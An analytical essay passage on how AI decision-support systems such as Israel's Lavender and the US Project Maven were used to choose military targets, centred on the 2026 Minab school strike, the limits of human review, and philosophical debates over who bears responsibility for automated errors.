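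Six anonymous officers who chose to speak to a journalist cannot show how common such feelings were. Later reports add less independent evidence than their number suggests. McKernan and Davies (2024), in *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, reported the story for the Guardian, but +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024). *NAZA* contains interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, wrote that they had already published some of this testimony in earlier investigations, so the six and the 24 probably overlap. The Washington Post's three sources are better corroboration, but only of how Lavender scores people.

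The film also shows why feelings are a poor guide here, since its speakers include people who regretted what they had done and others who saw themselves as cogs in a necessary war. News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026) quotes Abraham as saying that some spoke out of indifference and some out of pride, while other potential sources refused for fear of reprisals. The directors chose not to dwell on their speakers' motives so that attention would stay on the victims.

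One officer in the film said he had known of hundreds of cases in which families were going about their lives when he cleared a strike. He described hearing a television, prayers, a crying baby and a man talking to his wife. When asked why he approved the strikes, he answered, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." His equipment had brought him closer to the victims, much as a drone's camera does. He explained his approvals by the aim of the campaign, which in Bandura's terms is an appeal to a cause, and did not say that a computer had decided.

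### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. In a statement published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describe Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. They say the Gospel combines data from different sources and suggests objects for an analyst to research. The analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve any resulting target. Neither program may be the sole basis for identifying a target. The IDF say both make analysts better informed and reduce mistakes.

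They add that the people who identify targets do not decide whether to strike them. JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* quotes a military source who listed five stages: intelligence work, operational planning, legal review, a commander's authorisation, and a further assessment as new information arrives. The rules require an individual estimate of civilian harm for each strike, and the source said commanders had cancelled or refused many strikes because of the risk to civilians. JTA's *Documentary alleging Israel committed wanton killing in Gaza gets standing ovation* (2026) reports that the military said in 2024 that it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

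After *NAZA* appeared, the military published a ten-page response, which Fabian summarised for the Times of Israel in *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*. The military said that artificial intelligence had never independently selected a target, and that the people interviewed usually knew only the early intelligence stages and were speculating about the rest. It complained that the film left out the planners, lawyers and commanders who review strikes, Hamas's practice of operating among civilians, and Israel's warnings before attacks. It also said the film-makers had not put their allegations to the military before release.

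Much of this is a denial that machines act alone, which does not address the officers' claim that people approved the targets too quickly. The written rules require analysts to examine targets independently, but an officer can break that rule by giving each name 20 seconds, or his superiors can suspend it for a few weeks.

The military's point about the later stages is stronger. An intelligence officer who thought he was authorising a bombing may only have been passing a name to planners who could reject it. The film-makers reply that their sources included people who took part in final authorisations, and that they checked testimony against classified documents. Even if most witnesses saw only the first stages, later ones can catch a mistaken identity only if somebody examines the evidence again. A lawyer who accepts that the target is a militant may carefully weigh the harm to the target's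 neighbours without discovering that the target is a policeman. The JNS source said that legal advisers also review the intelligence, but did not say how thoroughly.

The military could settle much of this by publishing how long analysts spent on each name, how many names they rejected, and how often lawyers or commanders overturned an identification. David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against jumping to conclusions because Israel had not given outsiders access to its system. In The National's *Israel’s AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), he added that if things were going wrong, the cause was the rules people had set, not malfunctioning machines.

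### What commanders decided

The reports largely support Omand's view. The table separates what the software did from the human decisions that the officers and later reports describe. The military disputes several of these descriptions.

| Step | What the software did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Marking suspects | Scored each person | Where to set the threshold |
| Checking names | Supplied the list | How much checking to require |
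| Finding the suspect | Signalled that he was home | To attack homes, often at night |
| Estimating civilian harm | Counted active phones | How many deaths to accept |
| Choosing a weapon | No reported part | To use unguided bombs on junior suspects |

The most important human decision was how many civilian deaths to accept. The officers said that in the early weeks commanders accepted 15 or 20 for a junior suspect and, in some cases, more than 100 for a senior commander. greatreporter describes a separate investigation, based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It traced the change in accepted civilian deaths to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, which let mid-ranking officers approve attacks on low-ranking fighters that risked killing up to 20 civilians. People wrote that order, and an army using paper files could have applied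 the same limit, although it would have found fewer suspects.

The military acknowledges numerical thresholds but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be. It says that officer still had to judge whether the expected harm was excessive, and it denies ever authorising strikes automatically up to a fixed number. The two accounts are closer than they look, because the effect of a threshold depends more on how often officers refuse strikes than on the wording of the order. If a major may approve up to 20 deaths, the rule is a safeguard only if he often refuses strikes below that number, and it becomes a general permission if he almost never does.

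Rehak treats the limits on civilian deaths as part of the software and calculates that attacking 100 targets was set to cause at least 1,500 to 10,000 civilian deaths, by multiplying 100 by limits of 15 and 100 deaths per target. But a limit is the most deaths a commander may accept, so these figures are maximums for strikes that stay within the limits. The actual toll could be far lower, or higher if the estimates were wrong. Woodcock cites a figure from the arms company Elbit Systems of 850,000 detections by the end of 2025, and suggests that Israel may therefore have targeted around half of Gaza's population and infrastructure. But the figure includes Lebanon, and real-time detections can include vehicles and count the same object many times, so it does not show how many people Lavender marked.

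One participant in the film *NAZA* said that commanders approved risking 500 civilian deaths to kill a single target. The military says it never planned, approved or carried out a strike with an expected toll anywhere near that, and the film does not establish that any strike killed 500 people.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also pressed the military for more targets, according to the +972 investigation that TRT Haber summarised. Two days into the war, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the military had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. When Halevi replied that those were the approved targets, Netanyahu told him to bomb with whatever he had. If this account is accurate, the software helped to meet a demand for targets that politicians had already made.

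### Who has had to answer

No known court case or military prosecution has centered on the use of Lavender, the Gospel or "Where's Daddy?". The military says its assessments after strikes have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents, and that it responds to suspected crimes with disciplinary or criminal action where warranted. TRT Haber, again citing +972, reports that by August 2026 investigators had examined only about 150 files, out of tens of thousands of attacks, and that no senior officer had stood trial. The two counts may refer to different stages of review. Neither shows whether anyone asked how a program's recommendation became a target.

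The +972 investigation also alleges that when a strike killed someone Lavender had marked, the military recorded that person as a terrorist. This would hide Lavender's mistakes, because an investigator who relied on such records would find no wrongly marked people among the dead. Withdrawing treatment from every patient with a poor APACHE score would hide that score's mistakes in the same way.

In its reply to *NAZA*, the military accepted that its soldiers feel a moral weight, and said that the burden of the decisions "reflects the seriousness with which they were made". This does not follow, since an officer can feel the full weight of a decision he made in 20 seconds.

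The legal threats reported after the film's release were aimed at the people who made it and spoke in it. Netanyahu demanded that the state prosecute the soldiers who had spoken in the film, and WBOI reports that he threatened to revoke the directors' citizenship. Eyal Zamir, by then chief of staff, told the military's top lawyer to examine possible legal measures against the film-makers.

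## Project Maven, from Somalia to the 2026 Iran war

The closest American counterpart to Israel's targeting programs is Project Maven. The Department of Defense started it in 2017 to remedy information overload, one of the two obstacles that Adams thought would prevent people from directing wars. By 2026, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using it to help choose targets in Iran. On the first day of the war there, an American missile hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab.

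### From drone video to a targeting platform

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project. She said that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran it day to day, was an intelligence officer frustrated by the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Roadside bombs were killing Americans, and he had only analogue records to track the bombs. Cukor wanted to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI directly to the officers who run operations. This saves time, but intelligence staff are the people most likely to know that a record is out of date.

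Google was the military's first technology partner on Project Maven. It left in 2018 after protests, and the data analytics company Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main parts of the project. Contractors trained computer vision algorithms to identify objects such as vehicles, using huge numbers of images and drone videos. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which combines video, satellite images, radar and text on one screen.

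A detection becomes a strike in several steps. The software marks an object in an image, and an operator can move that detection into a "workflow", a queue of potential targets for military leaders to consider. According to Military Times, the system then classifies the target, recommends a weapon and plans the strike. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers and lawyers review the proposal. A commander approves or rejects it, and a crew launches the weapon. The process is shorter for a building the military has known about for years, because it is already in a database and nobody needs to detect it.

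Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the software in a Palantir video in March 2026. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes him as saying that this work once took eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand. Ending the manual transfers saves labour but may also remove some judgement, because a clerk who copies a target's details from one system to another has to read them and may notice something odd.

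Reports differ on what large language models add. Lyngaas's sources said AI tools such as Anthropic's Claude sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets for commanders. Military Times reports that Claude also ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, whereas Military Times attributes hundreds of sets of coordinates to the software as a whole. Manson said Central Command had confirmed using a variety of AI tools but had not named Maven.

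The legal drafting deserves more attention than the numbers. Lawyers have to look for supporting facts when they write a justification themselves, but may check only whether the argument holds together when they receive a finished draft. If the record wrongly describes a school as a naval base, a program can write a coherent legal argument for bombing the school.

Published accuracy figures are old and cover only object recognition. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and Maven's fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Manson's book as reporting that the first generation of models at times scored below 10 percent in new terrain. The software used over Iran was at least two years newer. A single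 percentage also doesn't show which mistakes a program makes. Overlooking 40 of 100 tanks means the commander loses some targets, but farmers may die if 40 of the 100 objects the program labels as tanks are tractors.

A correct detection can still lead to the deaths of the wrong people. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the American raid of October 2019 on the Syrian compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to Barakat, a survivor, the people inside were three farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed his two friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. An accuracy test would count this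 detection as a success because there was a vehicle, but it would not assess the fatal step, which was interpreting what Maven had detected.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

The US military brought Maven to an air base in Somalia in December 2017. The military had been fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, there for over a decade. It had first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. The project's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

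In November 2026 Shabibi used records from Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, to compare alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures. The fourth column is deaths divided by strikes.

| Period | Strikes | Minimum civilian deaths | Deaths per strike | Strikes with reported civilian harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before | 64 | 25 | 0.39 | About 1 in 7 |
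| Two years after | 153 | 79 | 0.52 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from striking more often and 19 from more deaths per strike. The change in the last column could easily be chance, because it is based on only about nine harmful strikes in the first period and somewhat more than 30 in the second.

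One would expect more strikes from software designed to find more targets faster, but also from looser rules. The Intercept (2019) reported that President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which lifted Obama-era restrictions requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, adds that the 2017 changes also let lower levels of command authorise strikes. The military also began to use private contractors more extensively.

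The rules changed in March, nine months before Maven arrived, so more than a third of the "before" period already fell under the looser ones. A month-by-month count would be more informative, because it could show whether strikes and deaths began to climb in March or in December. But it couldn't separate the effects of the looser rules from those of Maven after December. For that, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

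The death counts are also uncertain. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that 91 to 167 civilians have died since 2007 in incidents where US forces confirmed the harm or Airwars judged the local reporting to be fair. US forces had confirmed five deaths. The study's two minimums add up to 104 deaths in only four years, more than Airwars' minimum of 91 for the whole campaign. The study therefore probably includes incidents with weaker evidence, unless Airwars has since revised its records.

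The study shows that reported civilian harm rose after Maven arrived, but not that Maven caused the rise. It is more useful against a Palantir spokesperson's claim that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians", because Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or improved accuracy in Somalia. Maven may still have done so, since looser rules could have hidden an improvement. But a company that makes such a claim should be able to produce evidence for it.

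### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. This average doesn't measure how long anyone spent deciding on a target, because planners may have chosen targets before the attack and many people may have worked on them at once. It therefore isn't comparable to the 20 seconds that an Israeli officer said he spent on each name in Gaza, which was the time one person took over one decision.

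Many of the targets were probably old. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials who said the base at Minab would have been a "deliberate" target, meaning one that planners select in advance. Central Command keeps a list of such targets, compiled over decades and examined by military lawyers. Reviewers would normally look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

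The final review before the Iran war was nevertheless hurried. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets. The time each target received depends on how many people shared the work. For example, 50 teams working five 12-hour days would have three hours for each of 1,000 targets. A commander who had to approve the whole list alone in those five days would have less than four minutes for each.

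Manson pointed out that the number of targets does not prove that AI made the pace possible either. An air force with a long list and plenty of missiles can strike many prepared targets without AI. AI probably matters more for "dynamic" targets, which planners identify too late for the usual preparation. Michael Kurilla, a retired general who led Central Command until 2025, said that the command had built a system to attack over 1,000 targets dynamically every 24 hours. The command has also said that processes that used to take hours or days sometimes take seconds with AI.

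*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean anything from finding a target to displaying it on a map.

### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The school building had once been inside the base, but satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The school later had its own website and was active on social media, according to a Reuters investigation. A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school in the opening hour of the war, while children were in class.

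Counts of the dead range from 156 to 168. Iranian state media reported 168. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* repeated that figure but noted that there was no final count. In April the prosecutor in Minab put the toll at 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, lists them as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. A fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The two later counts nearly agree, and the prosecutor's is itemised, so a total close to 157 is more credible than 168. Lyngaas attributes a toll of 168 children to Iranian state media, but that figure seems to be the total for all the dead.

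The UN mission found that the school was the missile's intended point of impact. So someone had aimed a working missile at the wrong place, as in the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. People briefed on the American inquiry's preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had drawn up the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder. The tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the outdated entry. The New York Times reported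 that they were using seven-year-old images.

The proposal then went to intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders. Officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg said confidence that the site was military remained high at every stage.

That confidence had little basis if everyone relied on the same record. If five reviewers each have a 20 percent chance of missing an error and investigate independently, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all read the same database entry instead, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the chance that the error survives may be close to 20 percent. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position when a second radar seemed to confirm a missile that wasn't there.

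### Time, stale data or deference

The deadline removed the last good opportunity to find the mistake, but a shortage of time explains only that last part of the failure. The entry had been wrong for about a decade, and an analyst had known about the changes for more than six years, so there had been time to correct it long before the final week of February. The haste was also partly a choice, because the United States was starting the attack and could have struck this building on the tenth day of the war or left it off the list.

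The military had also reduced the number of people who might have used that opportunity. Bloomberg reported that Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Ten people working five 12-hour days could spend 36 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, whereas one person could spend 3.6 minutes. Thirty-six minutes is enough to compare a recent satellite image with an old one and search for the address online. It is not known whether the full team would have reviewed this target.

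Stale data is the best-supported explanation, but CNN and Bloomberg both relied on people who knew about the same unpublished inquiry, so their reports are not fully independent evidence. The independent support comes from the satellite images and the school's website, which show that accurate information was available to anyone who looked.

Two reported findings support the claim that personnel deferred to the software. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that investigators named over-reliance on AI as a contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Bloomberg also found that some military personnel had expected Maven to detect inconsistent or outdated information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence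 its software was at fault.

If both accounts are accurate, some of the staff thought the software was checking the data, while its maker thought the staff were checking it. This would be an error of omission, like those of Skitka's volunteers, who missed problems that their automated aid had not flagged. It also fits Cummings's suggestion that people treat a computer as another member of the group and leave part of the work to it. But reviewers could have trusted an old paper file for the same reasons. They seem to have deferred mainly to a human classification that the software passed on, much as the crew of the Vincennes saw "F-14" on a screen because a colleague had typed it there.

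Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. They were right about where the error began, but they spoke in March, when the inquiry had barely started, and many were describing normal practice rather than what happened at Minab. Albergotti also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have exposed it. The search probably would have, but it is less certain that AI would have read the images correctly. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reported in November that when the testing company Vals AI gave current models satellite pictures from 2024 and 2025, some often marked the school as a military target.

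Blaming either humans or AI also obscures the decision by someone at Central Command or above to use a fast system for ranking and processing targets that relied on a database with known faults. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had described long-standing deficiencies in the database. Before the software was introduced, slow processing limited how many bad entries could lead to strikes in one day.

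None of this shows whether the people involved felt responsible. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* mentions that investigators interviewed service members who took part, but the Pentagon has not published what they said.

### Questions from Congress and the unpublished inquiry

In March, 46 Democratic senators and then more than 120 Democratic members of the House wrote to the Pentagon about the strike. The House members asked whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, and if so, whether a person had verified it. In July, lawmakers also demanded that the Pentagon release findings from the probe of the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

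According to The UnPopulist's *The Pentagon Under the ‘Most Transparent’ Administration Is Sitting on Its Report* (2026), President Trump first blamed Iran for the attack and later said he would accept the investigators' conclusions. In July he raised the possibility that AI had produced the pictures of the attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had acknowledged in May that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

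In September the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Unlike the charge of deliberately attacking civilians, this does not require showing that anyone meant to hit a school. The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply. The US government rejected its report.

The American findings were still unpublished in mid-September. A month later, officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months, and that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the elections of 3 November at the earliest. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has similar language.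 Under the House wording, the Pentagon could avoid delivering the report by never declaring the inquiry complete.

In September, Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, partly over the Minab strike and the cuts to civilian protection that preceded it. The elections passed without a known release. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the causes of the strike were still undisclosed.

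### Whether humans made the decisions

Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Taken literally, this is probably true. Accounts of the inquiry describe several people who reviewed the Minab site, and none suggests that Maven launched a missile on its own. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, though he was giving his opinion rather than reporting a finding.

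But a human also made the decision when an Israeli officer approved a name in 20 seconds. Hegseth's statement is reassuring only if the reviewers had a real chance of changing the outcome. The Pentagon could provide evidence of this by publishing how long reviewers spent on each target, which images they saw, how old those images were, and how many proposals they rejected. The number of rejections would not be enough by itself, because reviewers might reject good targets and approve bad ones.

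A better test would use mistakes that the examiners already know about. Airports test their security staff by sending dummy weapons through the scanners. Central Command could similarly run an exercise with 1,000 proposed targets, 50 of which are schools, clinics or other protected sites under false labels. Reviewers who caught 45 of them would be exercising judgement. If they caught only five, Hegseth's statement would still be literally true, but the review would do little to protect people living near a target.

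The Pentagon holds that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry would ask whether relying on the intelligence was reasonable. For the commander who approved the Minab strike, the answer depends largely on whether he could see how old the record was and whether he requested "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested it.

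The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was mostly about a different danger. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous warfare, while the Pentagon insisted on its right to use them for any lawful military purpose. Hegseth called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, an "ideological lunatic", and the two sides went to court. By November Anthropic had no contract with the Pentagon, while OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI did, according to 24tv.ua's *Це доступно кожному*. Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare would keep a person in the decision, but several people were already involved in the decision at Minab.

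### Tracing an error back to its cause

In 2022 the Department of Defense adopted a plan for reducing and responding to civilian harm, which included a centre for analysis and training. In May 2026 the department's inspector general published a review of how the department was carrying out the plan. The review found that the department had lost or reassigned staff, stopped funding a platform for managing civilian harm data, and let a senior steering committee stop meeting, Military Times reported in September. Earlier in the year, Politico reported that Hegseth had cut the centre's workforce by about 90 percent, although federal law requires the Pentagon to operate it.

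The review is relevant to whether anyone could find the causes of mistakes less famous than the Minab strike. It did not investigate Maven or Minab, so it cannot show that the cuts caused that strike. To blame or clear the software, an investigator has to match a reported death to a particular strike, the strike to a target record, and the record to what the software recommended and what the reviewers did about it. The abandoned platform would have helped with the first match. Without that match, even perfect Maven logs would not show which strikes went wrong.

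An earlier case suggests that it is also difficult to establish whether software helped to select a particular target. In February 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify the targets of recent American air strikes in Iraq. Airwars identified a civilian killed in those strikes as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) contrasts the official's boast about AI with Central Command's later answer that it "did not know". Without that knowledge, a command cannot learn from the software's mistakes. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised the same problem, and one proposed that the Pentagon's annual casualty reports cover the role of AI.

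The changes since the Minab strike give software more of the checking. Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify it. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. A program that compares the date of a record with newer images could well have prevented the strike, and would not be affected by fatigue after many targets. But some staff reportedly expected Maven to find outdated information even before it had these functions, and they now have more reason to leave that work to the software.

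## Who answers for an automated decision: the theories and the rules

After the Minab strike, software took over more of the target checking, so a program may approve the next wrong target without any person examining it. Some philosophers argue that nobody deserves blame for certain mistakes of this kind. Others expect people to blame somebody anyway, usually the operator.

### The responsibility gap

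The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about learning machines in general, not only weapons. People normally hold a machine's operator responsible for what it does, or its manufacturer if it does not work as promised. Matthias argued that this practice assumes someone can predict and control the machine, but a machine that changes its own rules through experience may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. He concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly answer for some of what they do.

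Three years later another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, made a similar argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots*. He imagined an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asked who would be to blame. His argument has four premises:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths.
2. People can fairly answer only for what they control or could foresee.
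3. Nobody controls or can foresee the choices of a sufficiently autonomous weapon.
4. The weapon cannot answer for its own choices, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

If all four are true, it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Responsibility depends largely on what a person has to foresee. An army might find in trials that a weapon mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a tank. A commander who releases it among 1,000 civilian vehicles can expect it to hit about five of them, although he cannot know which ones. Critics of the responsibility gap, including the philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith, reply that people who field a system are responsible for the risk they accept. By ordinary moral standards, too, a man who lets a savage dog loose in a park is to blame when it bites someone, even if he could not have known whom it would bite.

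Matthias's learning machine is a harder case, because its error rate may change from month to month. But a commander who knows this also knows he is relying on a machine nobody has tested in its present state. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Joseph Chapa, the philosopher who interviewed drone crews, said that small changes in a statistical AI system's inputs can substantially change its outputs. An official who understands that can foresee that the system will sometimes behave strangely, even if he cannot predict how. He may be reckless if he fields it among civilians anyway.

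This reduces the gap without closing it. If engineers tested a weapon thoroughly, the commander used it within its limits, and it still failed in a way no competent person would have anticipated, nobody deserves blame. The same is true when a fin snaps off a well-made bomb and it lands on a house, and few people think this possibility makes all bombing wrong. Sparrow's first premise therefore seems too strong. He could answer that the robot, unlike the fin, chose its victims. But that answer treats the software as an agent, and Cummings feared that thinking this way would let operators excuse themselves.

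Matthias and Sparrow wrote about machines that act without a person's approval. Their argument is weaker where people approve each target and the source of error is already known. Before the Minab strike, government auditors had reported faults in the target database, so the people who relied on it could foresee that some entries would be wrong.

### Blame that lands on the operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish thinks that blame usually goes to the wrong person instead of vanishing. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She argues that automation spreads control among designers, managers, machines and operators, while the public still looks for the person at the controls. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile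 Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

Devitt (2022) applies the idea to military teams of people and AI. Armies often attribute civilian deaths to "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions in war. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whose armed forces put them in situations where they cannot decide well. She expects society to punish these operators because it wants somebody to be accountable, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the systems escape punishment.

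Devitt also holds that blaming a person is fair only if he understood the situation, could intervene and was free to decide. A misinformed person is not to blame unless he kept himself from learning the truth. In decision support, this exception means that an officer who could have opened the image behind a label but never did has no excuse, even if he did not know the truth when he approved the strike.

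The military record fits Devitt's prediction only partly. After the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns, reviewers singled out two officers who were close to the controls, and no one censured the people who had chosen the equipment and rules. But the military announced no discipline for either officer, and the Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike.

Civilian operators can face police, courts and insurers from outside their company. A soldier mostly faces his own superiors, who have a reason not to press him, because his best defence may be to point to the training and orders they gave him. Armed forces may therefore be more likely to blame no one than to put all the blame on an operator.

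Devitt wants to extend responsibility to military organisations. She draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who divides collateral damage into three kinds: genuine accidents, deaths that result systemically from rules, procedures and training, and deaths that commanders foresee and accept as proportionate. Crawford argues that armies wrongly treat the systemic deaths as accidents, although different policies would prevent many of them.

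Devitt acknowledges the objection that an organisation cannot feel guilt or shame. A more practical worry is that "the Army is responsible" can mean that no particular person has to explain anything. An organisation can pay compensation and change its procedures, but an inquiry can still ask the people who wrote its rules why they thought 20 seconds was enough to check a name.

### What a human's presence secures

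Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, argues that working within these systems weakens moral agency itself. People inside a system built for speed and data come to see other people as objects to classify and hesitation as delay. Adding a human to the decision then achieves little, because the system has already shaped that person's judgement. Cummings's moral buffer makes operators feel less responsible for decisions they are still able to judge. Schwarz goes further and doubts that they can still judge them properly.

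The drone crews Chapa describes are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, since some of them questioned or delayed strikes while working through screens. Schwarz could reply that they had time and a clear picture, which many users of targeting software lack. If she is right about those users, some of the blame should shift from them to the people who designed their working conditions.

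The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller questions how much human judgement is worth, arguing that critics of autonomous weapons compare the machines with an idealised soldier, when real soldiers are often frightened, angry or exhausted. This is a good reason to compare machines with actual crews, but it does not help much in deciding who should answer for a mistake, because even a machine that errs less often than a crew will make some mistakes.

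The philosopher Jovana Davidovic asks what human control is supposed to achieve. Some people want it to prevent mistakes, some want it so that somebody is accountable, and others want it because they think a machine's decision to kill offends human dignity. These aims can call for different arrangements. A junior officer who approves every target may add nothing to accuracy. A general who signs the conditions of attack beforehand and has to defend them later may provide better accountability.

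Researchers at the Dutch organisation TNO try to turn such aims into a design. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), they require that people make every moral decision, with enough time and information to make it. They compare giving someone an impossible military task to a car suddenly handing control to its driver in heavy traffic. If the driver then crashes, he becomes a scapegoat for the designers.

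The researchers separate "prior control", which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from "realtime control", exercised as it happens. Prior control allows time to think but the facts may change afterwards, while realtime control uses current facts but may leave no time to think. The researchers recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping the ability to adjust them late. This would suit a planned campaign, where officers could set limits on civilian deaths weeks before and still check on the day whether a building had become a school.

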